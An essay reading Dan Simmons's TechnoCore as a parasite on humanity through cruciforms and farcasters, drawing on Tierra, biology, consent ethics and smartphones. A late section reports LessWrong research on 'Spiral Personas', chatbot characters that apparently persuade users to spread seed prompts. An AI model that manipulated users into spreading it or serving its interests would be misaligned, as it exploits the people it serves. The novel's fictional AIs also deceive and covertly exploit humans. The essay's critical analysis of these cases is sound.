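The Core finds its other source of human minds in the Catholic Church. *Endymion* takes place 274 years after the first story, according to Penguin Random House's *Endymion*. By then the Church can raise the dead with the cruciform, the cross-shaped organism from the first novel, and the Core secretly makes the process work. In return, the Core gets access to the brains of billions of believers for as long as they live, whereas farcasters had given it access for only a moment at a time.

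### The cruciform before the Church tamed it

In *Hyperion*, the priest Paul Duré lives among the Bikura, about seventy small, placid people descended from the survivors of a crashed ship. Each has an organism called a cruciform on the chest. When one of the Bikura dies, the cruciform rebuilds the body and revives the person, but a little more of the mind is lost each time. After centuries of this, the Bikura are sexless, have no children and say very little.

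Duré has hoped for resurrection all his life, but he is horrified when he finds it. SuperSummary's *Hyperion Symbols & Motifs* quotes his verdict that the Bikura have gained immortality and "paid for it with their humanity and their immortal souls". He then gets a cruciform himself. He can't cut it out, and trying to leave the area causes unbearable pain. He finally nails himself to a tesla tree, a plant that discharges huge amounts of electricity, and repeatedly burns to death and revives for seven years until the cruciform detaches.

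Lenar Hoyt, the priest who finds Duré, ends up carrying Duré's cruciform as well as his own, and he is pope by the last two novels.

### The bargain between the Church and the Core

*The Rise of Endymion* opens on Pacem, the Church's capital, where all one and a half billion inhabitants carry the cruciform. Hoyt, who reigns as Julius XIV, has just died for the ninth time in office. He refuses to have his weak heart repaired because he thinks a pope should live out his natural span and the cardinals should then elect a new one, though they keep electing him.

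Hoyt carries both his own cruciform and Duré's, so Duré can also come back when Hoyt dies. Duré was once pope himself and opposes what the Church has become, so Cardinal Lourdusamy, the Vatican's secretary of state, makes sure he dies again and Hoyt returns.

The Core supplied the secret that "tamed the cruciform". Vatican insiders credit Lourdusamy with guiding Hoyt to it and so saving the Church from extinction. A painting in the cardinal's waiting room shows an archangel handing Hoyt the first tamed cruciform while Satan, in the form of the Shrike, looks on. The A.V. Club's review of *The Rise of Endymion* calls the arrangement between the Church and the Core a "secret pact", and Christianity Today's *Blest Be the Void That Binds* (1997) says the Church purchased the technology.

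Making the cruciform usable must have meant fixing the copying errors that ruined the Bikura. If each revival lost a tenth of the mind, a man revived eight times would have only 43 per cent of his left. Yet Lourdusamy has been dying and reviving for more than two centuries and is still the sharpest politician in the Vatican. Christianity Today explains that the cruciform records its bearer's personality and genes, but something has to check that record and repair it. If the Core does this, it probably needs its own copy of everyone's mind. This is an inference, but it would explain why the Church can't learn to do the work itself and stop relying on the Core.

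The Core also provides a starship drive that crosses human space almost instantly and kills everyone on board. When Julius dies, a dozen of these ships leave with the news, and their crews die on the way and revive after they arrive. The drive is of little use for carrying people without cruciforms, so the drive and the cruciform each make the other harder to give up. Most cardinals on distant worlds choose to vote by hologram rather than die and revive to attend in person.

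The cruciform also gives the Church a hold on its own members. Kirkus Reviews noted of *Endymion* that the Pax rules by possessing the cruciforms, and a government that controls resurrection can threaten to withhold it. Simmons told BookPage that he was interested in what happens when religion and power go together, not in predicting the future of Catholicism. He said people are "almost always corrupted by the control they wield" over others. The Vatican in the novel fits this description, but it also depends on the TechnoCore as its only supplier of cruciforms.

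### What the Core gets from a bearer

The Core can use the neurons of living cruciform bearers at any time. At one millisecond per crossing, the estimate for the Web was about 1,700 brains working continuously. If the Core took only 1 per cent of the capacity of each brain on Pacem, that one planet would supply the equivalent of 15 million brains, nearly nine thousand times as many. The cruciform also solves the farcasters' worst engineering problem. It stays in one body for life, so the Core has time to learn how that person's brain is wired and can leave a calculation running overnight.

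The Core also benefits when a bearer dies. According to *The Rise of Endymion*, it kills people when it needs more neural processing. Dead brains don't compute, but the Core may use each brain after the cruciform rebuilds it and before its owner wakes, when the owner's own thinking doesn't take up any of its capacity. One hour of this would give the Core over 120 times as much brain time as a daily farcaster user lent in eighty years.

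Revival makes the bearer grateful and dependent on the next one. Resurrection also draws energy from the Void Which Binds and permanently damages it, though neither the bearer nor the Church suffers from that damage.

It remains unclear whether the person who wakes up is the one who died. If the cruciform builds a copy from a record, the original believer may be dead, and the person who wakes may be someone else with the same memories. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this matters less than people think, as long as the memories and character carry on. On his view, Lourdusamy got what he wanted. Duré's horror at the Bikura doesn't depend on whether they are copies, because their memories and characters didn't carry on.

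### The empty worlds

Some worlds refused the cruciform. In *Endymion*, Raul and Aenea find two of them deserted: Hebron, settled by Orthodox Jews, and the Muslim world of Qom-Riyadh. *The Rise of Endymion* reveals that the inhabitants were taken away and stored, neither properly alive nor dead.

The Core has an obvious use for the people in storage. They wouldn't wear the cross that would have let it reach their brains, but they can't refuse while they are stored. This is close to Gladstone's prediction that the Core would keep captives underground for their synapses. The Church also benefits, since two populations that rejected its authority have disappeared.

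The Pax treats the Ousters worse still. Marszalski quotes a soldier who helped attack an Ouster asteroid and found that it was full of nurseries. He and his comrades used up their grenades on the babies and then turned their lances on the incubators. Marszalski blames this on an ethics that protects only people who seem similar enough to oneself. That explains the Pax fairly well but the Core less well, because the Core is just as willing to use Catholics.

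### What the later books correct

In his 1997 Locus interview, Simmons said that it can be "a dirty trick" when a writer continues a tale and the narrators turn out to be unreliable. This sometimes irritated him as a reader, and he hoped his own revisions wouldn't feel like a trick. He gave the interview a few months before *The Rise of Endymion* came out, so it shows that he was revising the story on purpose, but not that he had planned the revisions in 1989.

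| The earlier account | The later account |
|---|---|
| The Core lives in the farcaster network | The Core survives the network's destruction and works through the cruciforms |
| Farcasters are a Core technology for crossing space | Farcasters are openings into the Void Which Binds, and using them damages it |
| The Core uses people's brains while they are between portals | The Core uses bearers' brains throughout their lives, and kills people when it needs more |
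| Old Earth is gone, and the Core has built a copy | The planet is the original, and outsiders moved it |
| An unknown power, apparently the human god, cuts off the fatlines | Other minds live in the Void and object to the damage |

The Endymion novels cast the most doubt on the claim that the Core lived between the portals. Severn heard this from Ummon, and Gladstone destroyed the Web because of it. If it had been the whole truth, she would have destroyed the Core too. Perhaps the Core did live there and escaped in time. But if Ummon knew that it could survive elsewhere, he let Gladstone believe she was destroying it. In that case, she would have sacrificed her civilisation's transport to destroy only one of the Core's homes.

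Gladstone had asked where the Core keeps its hardware. Since the cruciforms now connect the Core to its hosts, the best answer may be that the hardware is in believers' chests. It would be much safer there than in the farcaster network, because Gladstone could order her forces to blow up the singularity spheres, but no government could order them to kill its own citizens.

The Endymion novels mostly drop Ummon's war of the gods, but his remark that the Core enslaved people with its devices fits the Pax even better than it fit the Web.

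The correction about farcasters changes the moral position of the people who used them. In a passage that Christianity Today quotes, Raul describes the Void as "structured from thought and feeling" and as part of the universe's awareness of itself. Aenea teaches that people can learn to hear the dead there. Billions of people who commuted by farcaster twice a day were therefore unknowingly damaging something that holds thoughts, feelings and the voices of the dead.

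There is good evidence that Simmons had planned some of this before he wrote the Endymion novels. Near the end of *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the power that shuts down the fatlines tells humans that they have been misusing the channel and disturbing others who need it, and that they can have it back once they understand what it is for. That book leaves the message unexplained, but the last two novels explain it consistently.

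According to a sentence that Christianity Today also quotes, the Core never found a way, in all the centuries of the Web, to use these portals without leaving a pattern of neutrinos. Human physicists might therefore have detected it moving through the farcasters if they had known what to look for, but they still wouldn't have learned what it was doing with travellers' brains.

Gladstone's decision to destroy the farcasters may still have been the right one, though it looks less like a victory after *Endymion*. She was wrong to think she had finished off the Core, but she stopped the invasion and kept billions of people out of the labyrinths. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction goes too far when it says the destruction of the farcasters turns out to have been a gimmick.

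Several problems remain. The Bikura were wearing cruciforms centuries before the Web fell. If the Core made the cruciforms, it already had a far better way to use brains than the farcasters, and it isn't clear why it waited, though time travel could explain this. Aenea and Raul also spend much of *Endymion* travelling through old farcasters, which is a problem if every crossing does damage. And the Shrike changes sides without a fully satisfying reason.

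The corrected account is also weak because it relies on Aenea about as heavily as the first one relied on Ummon. Raul narrates much of it, and he is in love with her. But readers have better grounds for trusting her than for trusting Ummon. She travels through the Void without a portal after saying that people can, and her blood frees people from the cruciform as she said it would.

### Aenea's blood

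Aenea offers her followers a communion in which they drink a little of her blood, usually mixed with wine. The blood changes their bodies so that they can no longer carry a cruciform. They can also begin to sense the Void and, with practice, hear the dead and the living through it. A few learn to travel through it. According to Marszalski, the change is permanent and passes to their children. In the novel, Jesus had tried the same thing with his own blood, but his disciples misunderstood him and founded a religion.

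People who drink Aenea's blood give up resurrection and will die once, at the usual age or sooner, while neighbours who keep their cruciforms may still be alive in three hundred years. Christianity Today points out that Simmons softens this sacrifice, because people who learn to enter the Void live on in some form as part of the universe. The criticism is fair, since Aenea's followers have to give up bodily immortality but don't have to accept that death is the end, which would be much harder.

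Aenea's blood and the cruciform both put something into the body that joins it to an enormous shared network. *Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos* reads the novels as calling for kinds of freedom that recognise human connection and rejecting those that divide people. But the Pax also connects people, more tightly than any society before it. The important difference is who can use the connection. Aenea's followers can feel one another through the Void, while the Core uses the cruciforms without their bearers noticing.

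Aenea also asks for people's consent. Her shortest sermon is "Choose again", and Marszalski stresses that people take her blood willingly. Simmons agreed when BookPage's interviewer suggested that the freedom to choose one's own fate was the third great power in the novels, after the Church and artificial intelligence.

She doesn't live up to this perfectly. Her followers' children inherit a change they never chose, although parents make many such choices for their children, and children in the Pax are also pressured to take the cross. It is harder to excuse how she shares her death. As the Church's agents torture and burn her, she sends her thoughts and feelings through the Void to most of humanity, and nobody had agreed to experience them. This starts the rebellion that brings down the Pax. The best defence is that she showed people something true and left them to decide what to do about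 it.

### A traveller, a believer and a captive

The Core uses the brains of a farcaster traveller, a believer with a cruciform and a captive from Hebron. These wrongs differ in kind as well as degree. Whether someone is worse off, whether they agreed, and whether their agreement mattered to anyone are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others.

A defender of the Core could make a strong case that it does the traveller no harm. It uses her brain for less than thirty seconds in her whole life. The crossing takes no time for her, so it doesn't interrupt her thoughts, and she comes out unchanged. In return she can live by one sea and work beside another. She would have had no farcaster if the Core hadn't wanted one. Harming someone usually means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the Core seems to have left her better off.

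Something similar has happened in real life. From 2007, a system called reCAPTCHA asked people to prove they were human by typing distorted words. Some came from scanned books and newspapers that software couldn't read, so millions of people transcribed old print a few seconds at a time, mostly without realising it. A woman sued Google, which had bought the system, for using her labour without telling her. A judge dismissed the case in 2016, partly because she hadn't shown that typing one more word for a free email account had caused her any loss.

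The lawyer's argument holds on the question of harm, but a harmless act can still be wrong. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), imagined a stranger who lets himself into your house while you're out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You lose nothing and may never find out, but he has still wronged you, because it's your bed and he didn't ask. Using someone's brain without asking is a much more personal intrusion.

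The Core might reply that the traveller would have agreed if asked. She might have agreed at once to lend it a millisecond of her brain in exchange for travel between the stars, but she would have withdrawn her consent if it had added that it was building a god and that some of the builders wanted to kill her. When the SETI@home project asked people in 1999 to lend their idle computers to the search for alien signals, millions volunteered, knowing what the computers were for.

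So the Core treats her merely as a means, in Immanuel Kant's sense. Kant accepted that people use one another, as a passenger uses a taxi driver, but he objected to using people in ways that ignore their standing to refuse. The Core arranged things so that the question of her refusing could never come up. The later novels add a problem unrelated to her rights. Her crossing damages the Void, so the Core has made her harm others, however little she suffers herself.

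The believer agreed to the cruciform and gained enormously from it, since without it he would have died at eighty and stayed dead. His complaint is that he didn't know what he was agreeing to.

John Moore, an American leukaemia patient, had a similar complaint. In 1976 doctors removed his spleen to treat the disease. His physician didn't tell him that he also had an interest in the cells, which he used to develop a valuable cell line. In 1990, the year *The Fall of Hyperion* was published, the Supreme Court of California ruled that Moore didn't own the cells but that his doctor should have told him about the plan. Without that disclosure, Moore's consent was defective even though the operation had helped him.

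Whether a believer benefits from the cruciform depends on what the Core does with him. If it only borrows some spare capacity while he sleeps, he gains far more than he loses. If it kills him whenever it has a difficult calculation, he is much worse off, though possibly still better off than with one short life. And if the man who wakes up is only a copy, the extra life belongs to somebody else. A believer can't weigh these possibilities when he doesn't know that they exist. Father Captain Federico de Soya, a priest and Pax officer who has died and revived in the hunt for Aenea, eventually renounces his cruciform. But the massacre of Ouster children is what turns him against the Pax, so even his case doesn't show what an ordinary believer would do if he knew everything the Core might be doing to him.

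The captive has lost everything without agreeing to any of it. The Core's only defence is that she doesn't suffer, because she isn't conscious. Thomas Nagel answered this kind of argument in his essay *Death* (1970) by imagining an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but something terrible has happened to him, because he has lost the life he would otherwise have had. The Bikura closely resemble his example, and a woman in storage has even less than they do.

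Her case also shows why it matters that the Core uses people and not just human tissue. Marszalski quotes Aenea saying that humans themselves first used human DNA to make AIs more intelligent. That may have been reckless, but DNA in a machine isn't a person with plans of her own, as the woman from Hebron was.

If the Core had been honest, it could probably have kept most of its travellers and a surprising number of its believers. Plenty of people would lend out part of their brain at night for another three hundred years of life. They might accept some risk from the Core, as people do with surgery. But the Core would have had to tell them that it might kill them when it ran short of processing power, and that it was holding the people who had refused.

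## Is the TechnoCore a parasite?

In *The Rise of Endymion*, Aenea explains that the TechnoCore descends from tiny programs that copied themselves, and that some of them evolved into parasites. She thinks this ancestry is why the Core has no empathy.

A parasite lives on or in a host and benefits at the host's expense. Mutualists both benefit from their relationship, while a commensal benefits and leaves its host more or less unaffected. Biologists use "symbiosis" for any close and lasting association between species, including all three of these. So EBSCO's description of the AIs as having evolved in a "symbiotic relationship" with humankind leaves open who was benefiting. By these definitions, the Core is a parasite in some periods of its history and closer to a mutualist in others.

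Simmons took the Core's origin from a real experiment. In the novel's acknowledgements he thanks Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, whose book *Out of Control* (1994) describes artificial life evolving from 80-byte creatures. The Czech edition, *Endymionův vzestup* (2021), mistakenly gives their size as 80 bits, which would hold only sixteen of their instructions. Simmons also thanks a friend for going into cyberspace to recover about forty pages of the book that the TechnoCore had seized. He later told the writer Philip Purser-Hallard that Kelly's book had the best discussion of how people relate to their autonomous creations.

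The experiment was Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware in 1990. *Hyperion* had come out the year before, so Simmons must have added this ancestry after he invented the Core.

### How Tierra works

Biologists have only one example of life to study, and visiting other planets to find more isn't practical. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) proposed making a second example inside a computer. He counted a system as alive if it copied itself and could go on evolving without a fixed limit. Computer viruses copy themselves but can't evolve this way, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it.

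He therefore invented a simulated computer with a more forgiving language. It has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching for a pattern instead of using an exact address, much as one molecule fits another. The simulation also kept the creatures from escaping, because they were only data on the real machine.

Ray put one program, the ancestor, into a block of memory that he called the soup, which had room for 60,000 instructions. The ancestor was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Each program had its own simulated processor, and the programs took turns running. A program could read or run its neighbours' code but couldn't overwrite it.

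The system mutated programs by flipping random bits throughout the soup and, more often, by making errors when a program copied itself. Instructions also occasionally misfired, so that one meant to add 1 might add 2 or nothing.

On Ray's laptop, the ancestor's descendants filled the soup to its limit of 80 per cent in about two minutes. A part of the system called the reaper then removed programs to make room. Newborn programs joined the bottom of its queue, and it removed the one at the top. Programs that made errors moved up the queue, so faulty ones tended to die young, but even a program without errors would eventually reach the top.

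Ray hadn't designed any parasites. They usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which on the laptop meant less than half an hour.

### How a parasite copies itself

The parasite that Ray describes in most detail began with one flipped bit. The ancestor has a pattern of four markers, 1100, at the start of its copying routine, and another, 1110, at its own end. A mutation in instruction 42 turned the first pattern into the second. The mutant then mistook its middle for its end, measured itself as 45 instructions long, and produced a daughter containing only that much of its code. The daughter had no copying routine, but it could still reproduce:

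1. It finds the pattern that marks its beginning and stores the address.
2. It finds the pattern that marks its end, and subtracts to get its length, 45.
3. It reserves 45 places in memory for a daughter.
4. It searches for the copying routine. It doesn't have one, so the search spreads into its neighbours' code, usually to a distance of 200 to 400 instructions.
5. If it finds a host's routine, its processor starts running that code. The routine copies whatever the processor is pointing at, which is the parasite.
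6. When the routine finishes, the processor returns to the parasite's own code.
7. It splits off the daughter, gives her a processor of her own, and goes back to step 3.

The parasite uses its own processor and only borrows the host's instructions, so the host loses nothing directly. For this reason Ray calls these creatures "commensal parasites". They do harm by competing for space, and they have an advantage because a parasite has only 45 instructions to copy while a host has 80, so copying takes little more than half as long.

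This advantage depended on a setting that Ray chose. Small programs reproduce faster if every program gets the same amount of processor time, but being small helps much less if longer programs get proportionally more. Ray studied host-parasite relations in detail only in runs that favoured small programs.

Even there, parasites couldn't take over completely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to find a copying routine within reach. These errors moved them up the reaper's queue and they died, which let the hosts recover. Some hosts of 79 instructions became immune to the original parasite, but a parasite of 51 instructions then overcame that immunity.

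The next creatures to appear exploited the parasites. One of them, which Ray calls a hyper-parasite, differs from the ancestor by only 19 instructions. It lets a parasite run its copying routine once, then replaces the stored location and length with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite.

The Core takes people's processing time, which makes it much more like a hyper-parasite than like Tierra's 45-instruction parasite. That parasite steals information but uses its own processing time. Ummon fears that the Ultimate Intelligence will in turn seize the AIs' processors.

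In Ray's runs, hyper-parasites wiped out the parasites. Because the hyper-parasites were closely related to each other, some of them evolved to cooperate. These cooperators were 61 instructions long and could copy themselves only if a similar neighbour passed the processor back to them. Then cheats of 27 instructions got between the neighbours and kept the processor. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told his university's magazine, the University of Delaware Messenger.

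### Does this ancestry explain the lack of empathy?

Tierra gives only weak support to Aenea's inference. The social creatures descended from hyper-parasites, yet they came to depend on their neighbours. They weren't aware of their neighbours, so this wasn't kindness, but it shows that the descendants of exploiters can start to cooperate quite soon.

The same has happened in biology. Mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy, descend from bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. Zhang Wang and Martin Wu argued in 2014 that these bacteria began as parasites that stole energy from their hosts. Other biologists dispute that, but mitochondria are clearly useful now. The human placenta also needs a protein whose gene came from a virus that infected our ancestors. Humans can feel empathy despite this ancestry, so descending partly from parasites does not rule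 it out.

A better version of Aenea's argument would start from the function of empathy. Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal argued in *Empathy* (2002) that it developed largely from parental care, because a mother who notices her infant's distress raises more of her young. A Tierra program does nothing for its daughter after the split, since the daughter needs no help, and goes straight on to the next copy. Creatures like that would never face selection pressure to notice what others feel.

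But this would be true even if Tierra had never produced a parasite. The ancestor that Ray wrote by hand wasn't a parasite, and it didn't care for its offspring either. So the Core's early history may explain why it didn't evolve empathy, but the parasites add little to that explanation.

The novels also describe many centuries of change between those first programs and the Core. Humans added human DNA to make the AIs cleverer, and later AIs designed their own successors. Over that much time an ancestor's habits might vanish, or somebody might preserve them on purpose because they were useful. Real Tierra programs never developed anything close to a mind. When Ray ran a later version across a network of computers, the programs didn't keep growing more complex as he had hoped.

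Johnny is a difficult case for Aenea because he comes from the Core and falls in love with her mother. She could reply that he learned to love from having a human body and a poet's memories, and she may well be right. But that would still mean an intelligence from the Core can learn empathy and overcome its ancestry. According to TV Tropes, the later books similarly suggest that the Core may eventually evolve to cooperate with humanity.

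### When do parasites become partners?

Biologists have watched a parasite evolve into a mutualist. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside insects and passes from a mother to her eggs. In laboratory tests in the 1980s, infected fruit flies from California laid noticeably fewer eggs than uninfected ones. Andrew Weeks and colleagues reported in 2007 that, after about twenty years, infected females were laying about 10 per cent more eggs than uninfected ones. The bacterium reaches new flies mainly through its host's eggs, so a strain that helps the fly lay more eggs can spread to more flies.

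This suggests that one condition for mutual benefit is that the parasite does well only if its host does. A parasite that spreads easily between strangers gains less from sparing its host, though it may still lose out if it kills the host before spreading.

A tapeworm that kills its host loses its home, but when the Core kills a believer, the cruciform rebuilds him and the Core can use his brain again. So the Core gains almost nothing by treating any one believer well, as long as the Church keeps reviving people and believers don't find out what the Core is doing.

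Hosts can also discourage cheating. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, known as clients, but they often prefer the clients' healthy mucus, and losing it leaves the clients open to infection. Scientific American's *How to Keep an Ocean Sunfish Clean* describes how clients prefer cleaners they have seen work without cheating. Clients also punish cheats, and cleaners cheat less when other clients are watching.

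None of this would work on the Core. A citizen of the Web has less protection than a fish at a reef, because she can't see what a farcaster does to the person ahead of her in the queue, and she couldn't go to a competing firm if she found out.

The Stables share some interests with people, since the Ultimate Intelligence threatens both. That bond is weaker than the one between *Wolbachia* and a fly, because it lasts only as long as the threat. But AIs and humans don't have to wait for evolution to change their behaviour. They can make an agreement and act on it the same day, if each side can check that the other is keeping it.

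A host can also become dependent without becoming better off. In 1966 the biologist Kwang Jeon found bacteria infecting the amoebae in his laboratory. Most of the amoebae died, but he kept the survivors going, and within a few years they couldn't live without the bacteria. As far as anyone could tell, they weren't living better than they had before the infection.

Ray made a pair of mutualists in Tierra by cutting his ancestor program into two overlapping pieces. Both had the self-examination code, but one had the copying loop and the other had the rest of the copying procedure. Each could reproduce only when the other was present. He didn't know whether such pairs ever evolved by themselves. His pair needed each other from the start, as Jeon's amoebae and their bacteria did after a few years, and they did no better than the single ancestor.

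### Who gains, who loses and who could leave?

Biologists can test for parasitism by removing the suspected parasite and seeing whether the host does better. Gladstone did something like this when she destroyed the farcasters, and millions of people died. Jeon's amoebae also died without their bacteria. Once a host depends on its partner, removing the partner shows how much the loss harms the host, but not whether becoming dependent was good for it. The deaths after the farcasters fell are therefore not enough to show that the Core was a mutualist.

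A fairer test compares people's lives with the Core to the lives they would have had without it. By that measure, most citizens of the Web were probably better off with farcasters until the Core turned against them.

| Period | What the Core gains | What people gain and lose | Could people leave? | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the secession | Machines to run on, which humans built and powered | Gain the AIs' work | Yes, probably by switching the AIs off | Mutualist |
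| The Web on an ordinary day | A home and brief use of many brains | Gain instant travel; lose moments of brain time that they never notice | In principle, but at a rising cost | Mutualist |
| The labyrinth plan | Continuous use of captive brains | Lose their freedom or their lives | No | Parasite |
| The Bikura | Unclear | Gain endless revival; lose their minds and their children | No, the pain stops them | Parasite |
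| Believers under the Pax | Use of their brains for life | Gain extra lives; lose parts of them when the Core kills | Yes, if they accept a final death | Depends on how often it kills them |
| Captives from Hebron and Qom-Riyadh | Probably the use of their brains | Lose everything | No | Parasite |

"Mutualist" describes only what each side gets from a relationship, so deceit doesn't rule it out, though the word may seem too kind for the Core's conduct in the Web. Two partners that benefit each other would still be mutualists if one were secretly planning to kill the other. This is a good reason not to use the biological term to settle moral questions.

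The answer also depends on the time scale. Over a single year of the Web, humans appear to benefit from their exchange with the Core, much as chickens benefit from being fed by a farmer who will later slaughter them. Over the whole period, the exchange made the labyrinth plan possible.

The Bikura are the clearest case of parasitism in the biological sense. *Sacculina*, a barnacle that invades crabs, stops its host from breeding but can keep it alive for years. The crab goes on eating and tends the parasite's eggs as if they were its own. Biologists measure harm mainly by how many surviving offspring a host leaves, so they would say the cruciform harms a childless, immortal Bikura even if he is content. Paul Duré was horrified by the cruciform for a different reason, but he would have agreed that it harms its host.

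The believers are harder to classify, because the novels don't say how often the Core kills them.

According to Ummon, the Volatiles call humanity "the parasite" and want to get rid of it. The label would be accurate only if humans harmed the Core more than they helped it. Humans in the Web give the Core a home and computing power, and they send out ships to build the next portal. The Volatiles might reply that humans could still switch off something important to the Core, but a partner could also be dangerous in that way.

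### AIs on better terms in "Orphans of the Helix"

Simmons's 1999 story "Orphans of the Helix", which won the Locus Award for best novella, takes place more than four and a half centuries after the Pax fell. About 600,000 people, nearly all of them asleep, are crossing unexplored space in a ship called the *Helix*. Five AIs, apparently once part of the Core, run the ship. Simmons names them after Japanese writers, including Bashō and Lady Murasaki.

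The ship picks up a distress call. Four of the five AIs think it's worth investigating, so they wake some of the crew, and the humans and AIs investigate together. They find a colony of Ousters and others living in a huge ring of trees around a star. Every fifty-seven years, an ancient machine arrives to harvest air, water and food from the ring. It destroys the colonists' homes because its program classes them as an infestation.

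The *Helix* could easily blow up the harvester, but its crew refuse because somebody may be living on what it collects. They vote to look for its owners first, and find them on a burnt-out planet inside a nearby red giant star. The owners like the planet too much to leave. They are appalled when one of the humans manages to communicate with them. They reprogram the harvester at once and even offer to kill themselves in atonement, but nobody wants them to.

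The sleepers are as much in the power of the ship's AIs as the captives from Hebron were in the Core's. But they chose the voyage and know what the AIs are doing for them, and there is no sign in the story that anyone is using their brains. The AIs also wake people when there is a serious decision to make, rather than deciding everything themselves.

But the arrangement isn't perfectly fair. To reach the owners before the harvester strikes again, the ship has to make a very short faster-than-light jump that could destroy it, and only the crew who are awake get to vote. The AIs and the crew risk the lives of several hundred thousand sleeping people without asking them, though the sleepers might have agreed and waking them all would have taken too long.

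The benefit to the AIs is less clear. They have a ship and useful work, and Aenea's son cures one of them, Bashō, of his psychological conflicts. Simmons doesn't describe how creatures that once farmed people came to look after them, so the story shows mutualism only after it has succeeded and offers little help in reaching it. The harvester is more instructive because it shows that a system can treat people as pests without anybody hating them, and that this can end once the owners find out, provided they care. The Core already knows what it is doing to people, so informing it wouldn't help.

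### Smartphones

In *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (2025), the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks applied the idea of a parasite to real technology. Some philosophers hold that a phone can become part of its owner's mind because it stores information for her as her own memory would. Brown and Brooks object that a person's memory doesn't normally serve someone else's interests. Downes (2025) summarises their view: a phone is a symbiotic partner that can do good or harm and partly serves the goals of the companies behind it.

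Brown and Brooks think the relationship between people and smartphones began as mutualism and became parasitic as apps got better at holding attention and collecting data. *Smartphones the parasite of the modern era*, a statement from Brown's university, ANU, limits the claim to "at least some of the time". To restore the balance, users would need to detect exploitation and respond to it. Brown doubts that individuals can do either very well, since the exploitation is mostly hidden and people have already handed over tasks such as navigation to their phones. She and Brooks therefore favour collective measures, such as limits on addictive features and Australia's ban on social media accounts for children.

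Their paper is about how to classify phones and doesn't measure what phones do to people. Noah Castelo and colleagues tried the biologists' removal test by asking 467 people to block the internet on their phones for two weeks, while still allowing calls and texts. They reported in 2025 that 91 per cent improved on at least one measure of attention, mental health or well-being. Participants knew the block was supposed to be good for them, which may have helped. All of them had volunteered, but only about a quarter kept the block on for most of the two weeks.

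The trial supports "at least some of the time" fairly well. People did better without some of their phone's functions, yet most couldn't or wouldn't give up those functions for two weeks. But nobody asked them to give up calls, and a person who lost maps, messages and banking together might well be worse off.

A phone is also an odd parasite because it gains nothing for itself. The company gets the money and the data through the phone, so if anything here is a parasite, it is the company. The farcaster has the same role in the novels, where the Core uses it to reach human neurons.

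### Chatbot personas that spread through their users

The most literal recent use of the word "parasite" is in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Adele Lopez had been reading about people who seemed to become delusional while talking to chatbots. She searched through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what the chatbots were doing.

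Lopez found people posting on behalf of AI characters that claimed to be conscious and talked in a mystical way about spirals and recursion. These "Spiral Personas", as she called them, persuaded their users to promote certain interests, including the creation of more personas. One way to create them was to post a "seed", text that another person could paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar character. Lopez thought most cases were parasitic, but she stressed that psychosis was the exception and that many cases seemed fairly harmless.

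A persona that users spread resembles Ray's 45-instruction parasite more closely than the TechnoCore does. It can't copy itself from one person's chat to another's, so it needs a user to do the copying, as the parasite needs its host's copying routine. The persona doesn't have to want anything, because seeds that make people post them will become more common if they spread further than seeds that don't.

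One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the users might think they were helping conscious beings in trouble, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism rather than parasitism. It could easily be both. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is also looking after what it takes to be a needy infant, and the cuckoo depends on that. The objection still matters for how to treat the users, who may be generous rather than foolish.

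Lopez's method can show that such personas existed, but not how common they were. People who post in public on behalf of a chatbot are unlikely to be typical, and she had no comparison group to show whether they were worse off than before. Sharma and colleagues studied a known number of Claude conversations and found that severe cases of the harms they looked for were rare, but they weren't counting Spiral Personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same search of Reddit as Lopez in much the same words, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

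It is harder to show that the personas spread at all. Many users might have met similar characters because the same chatbot tended to produce them. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, often drifted into spiritual language and sometimes exchanged spiral emojis, though no user had introduced these themes. Ray could read a parasite's code and trace its parents, but a Reddit post saying that an AI has "awakened" doesn't show whether the idea came from an earlier seed.

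An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could paste different seeds into fresh chats, with ordinary mystical writing as a control, then ask people who hadn't been told which text produced which persona to match them. If they could do it, the seeds would be passing on particular traits. If every chat produced the same character, that character would probably be coming from the model.

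*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, discusses what the comparison predicts. Evidence from *Wolbachia* suggests that a persona that lasts only as long as one user keeps talking to it should become gentler, because it ends if the user burns out or leaves. One that spreads mainly through posted seeds can exhaust its user and still spread. Nobody seems to have tested this yet, and companies may replace the models before the personas evolve much.

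OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model that many Spiral Persona users preferred, from ChatGPT in August 2025. It brought the model back for paying customers within days because so many people complained, then retired it from ChatGPT the following February. Most of those who complained had probably never heard of a Spiral Persona and just liked the model. But a company will find it harder to withdraw a product that its users defend, whether or not the product is good for them.

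## What have critics and people who work on AI made of the TechnoCore?

Critics agree that the TechnoCore behaves terribly but disagree about what Simmons was attacking. Some think he was warning readers about machines, and others think his real target was empire or organised religion. There is little evidence that the Core has influenced people who work on AI. Technology executives who cite a novel usually choose one by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks.

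### A game within a larger game

The critic John Clute, who wrote the entry on Simmons in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, reads the series as a "godgame", a story in which powerful beings manipulate people as part of a game. Simmons's horror novel *Carrion Comfort*, published the same year as *Hyperion*, is another. Its villains, split into two factions, take over people's minds, feed on their suffering and use them to play against each other. The Core also has factions and uses people's minds, though it seems to want their neurons more than their suffering.

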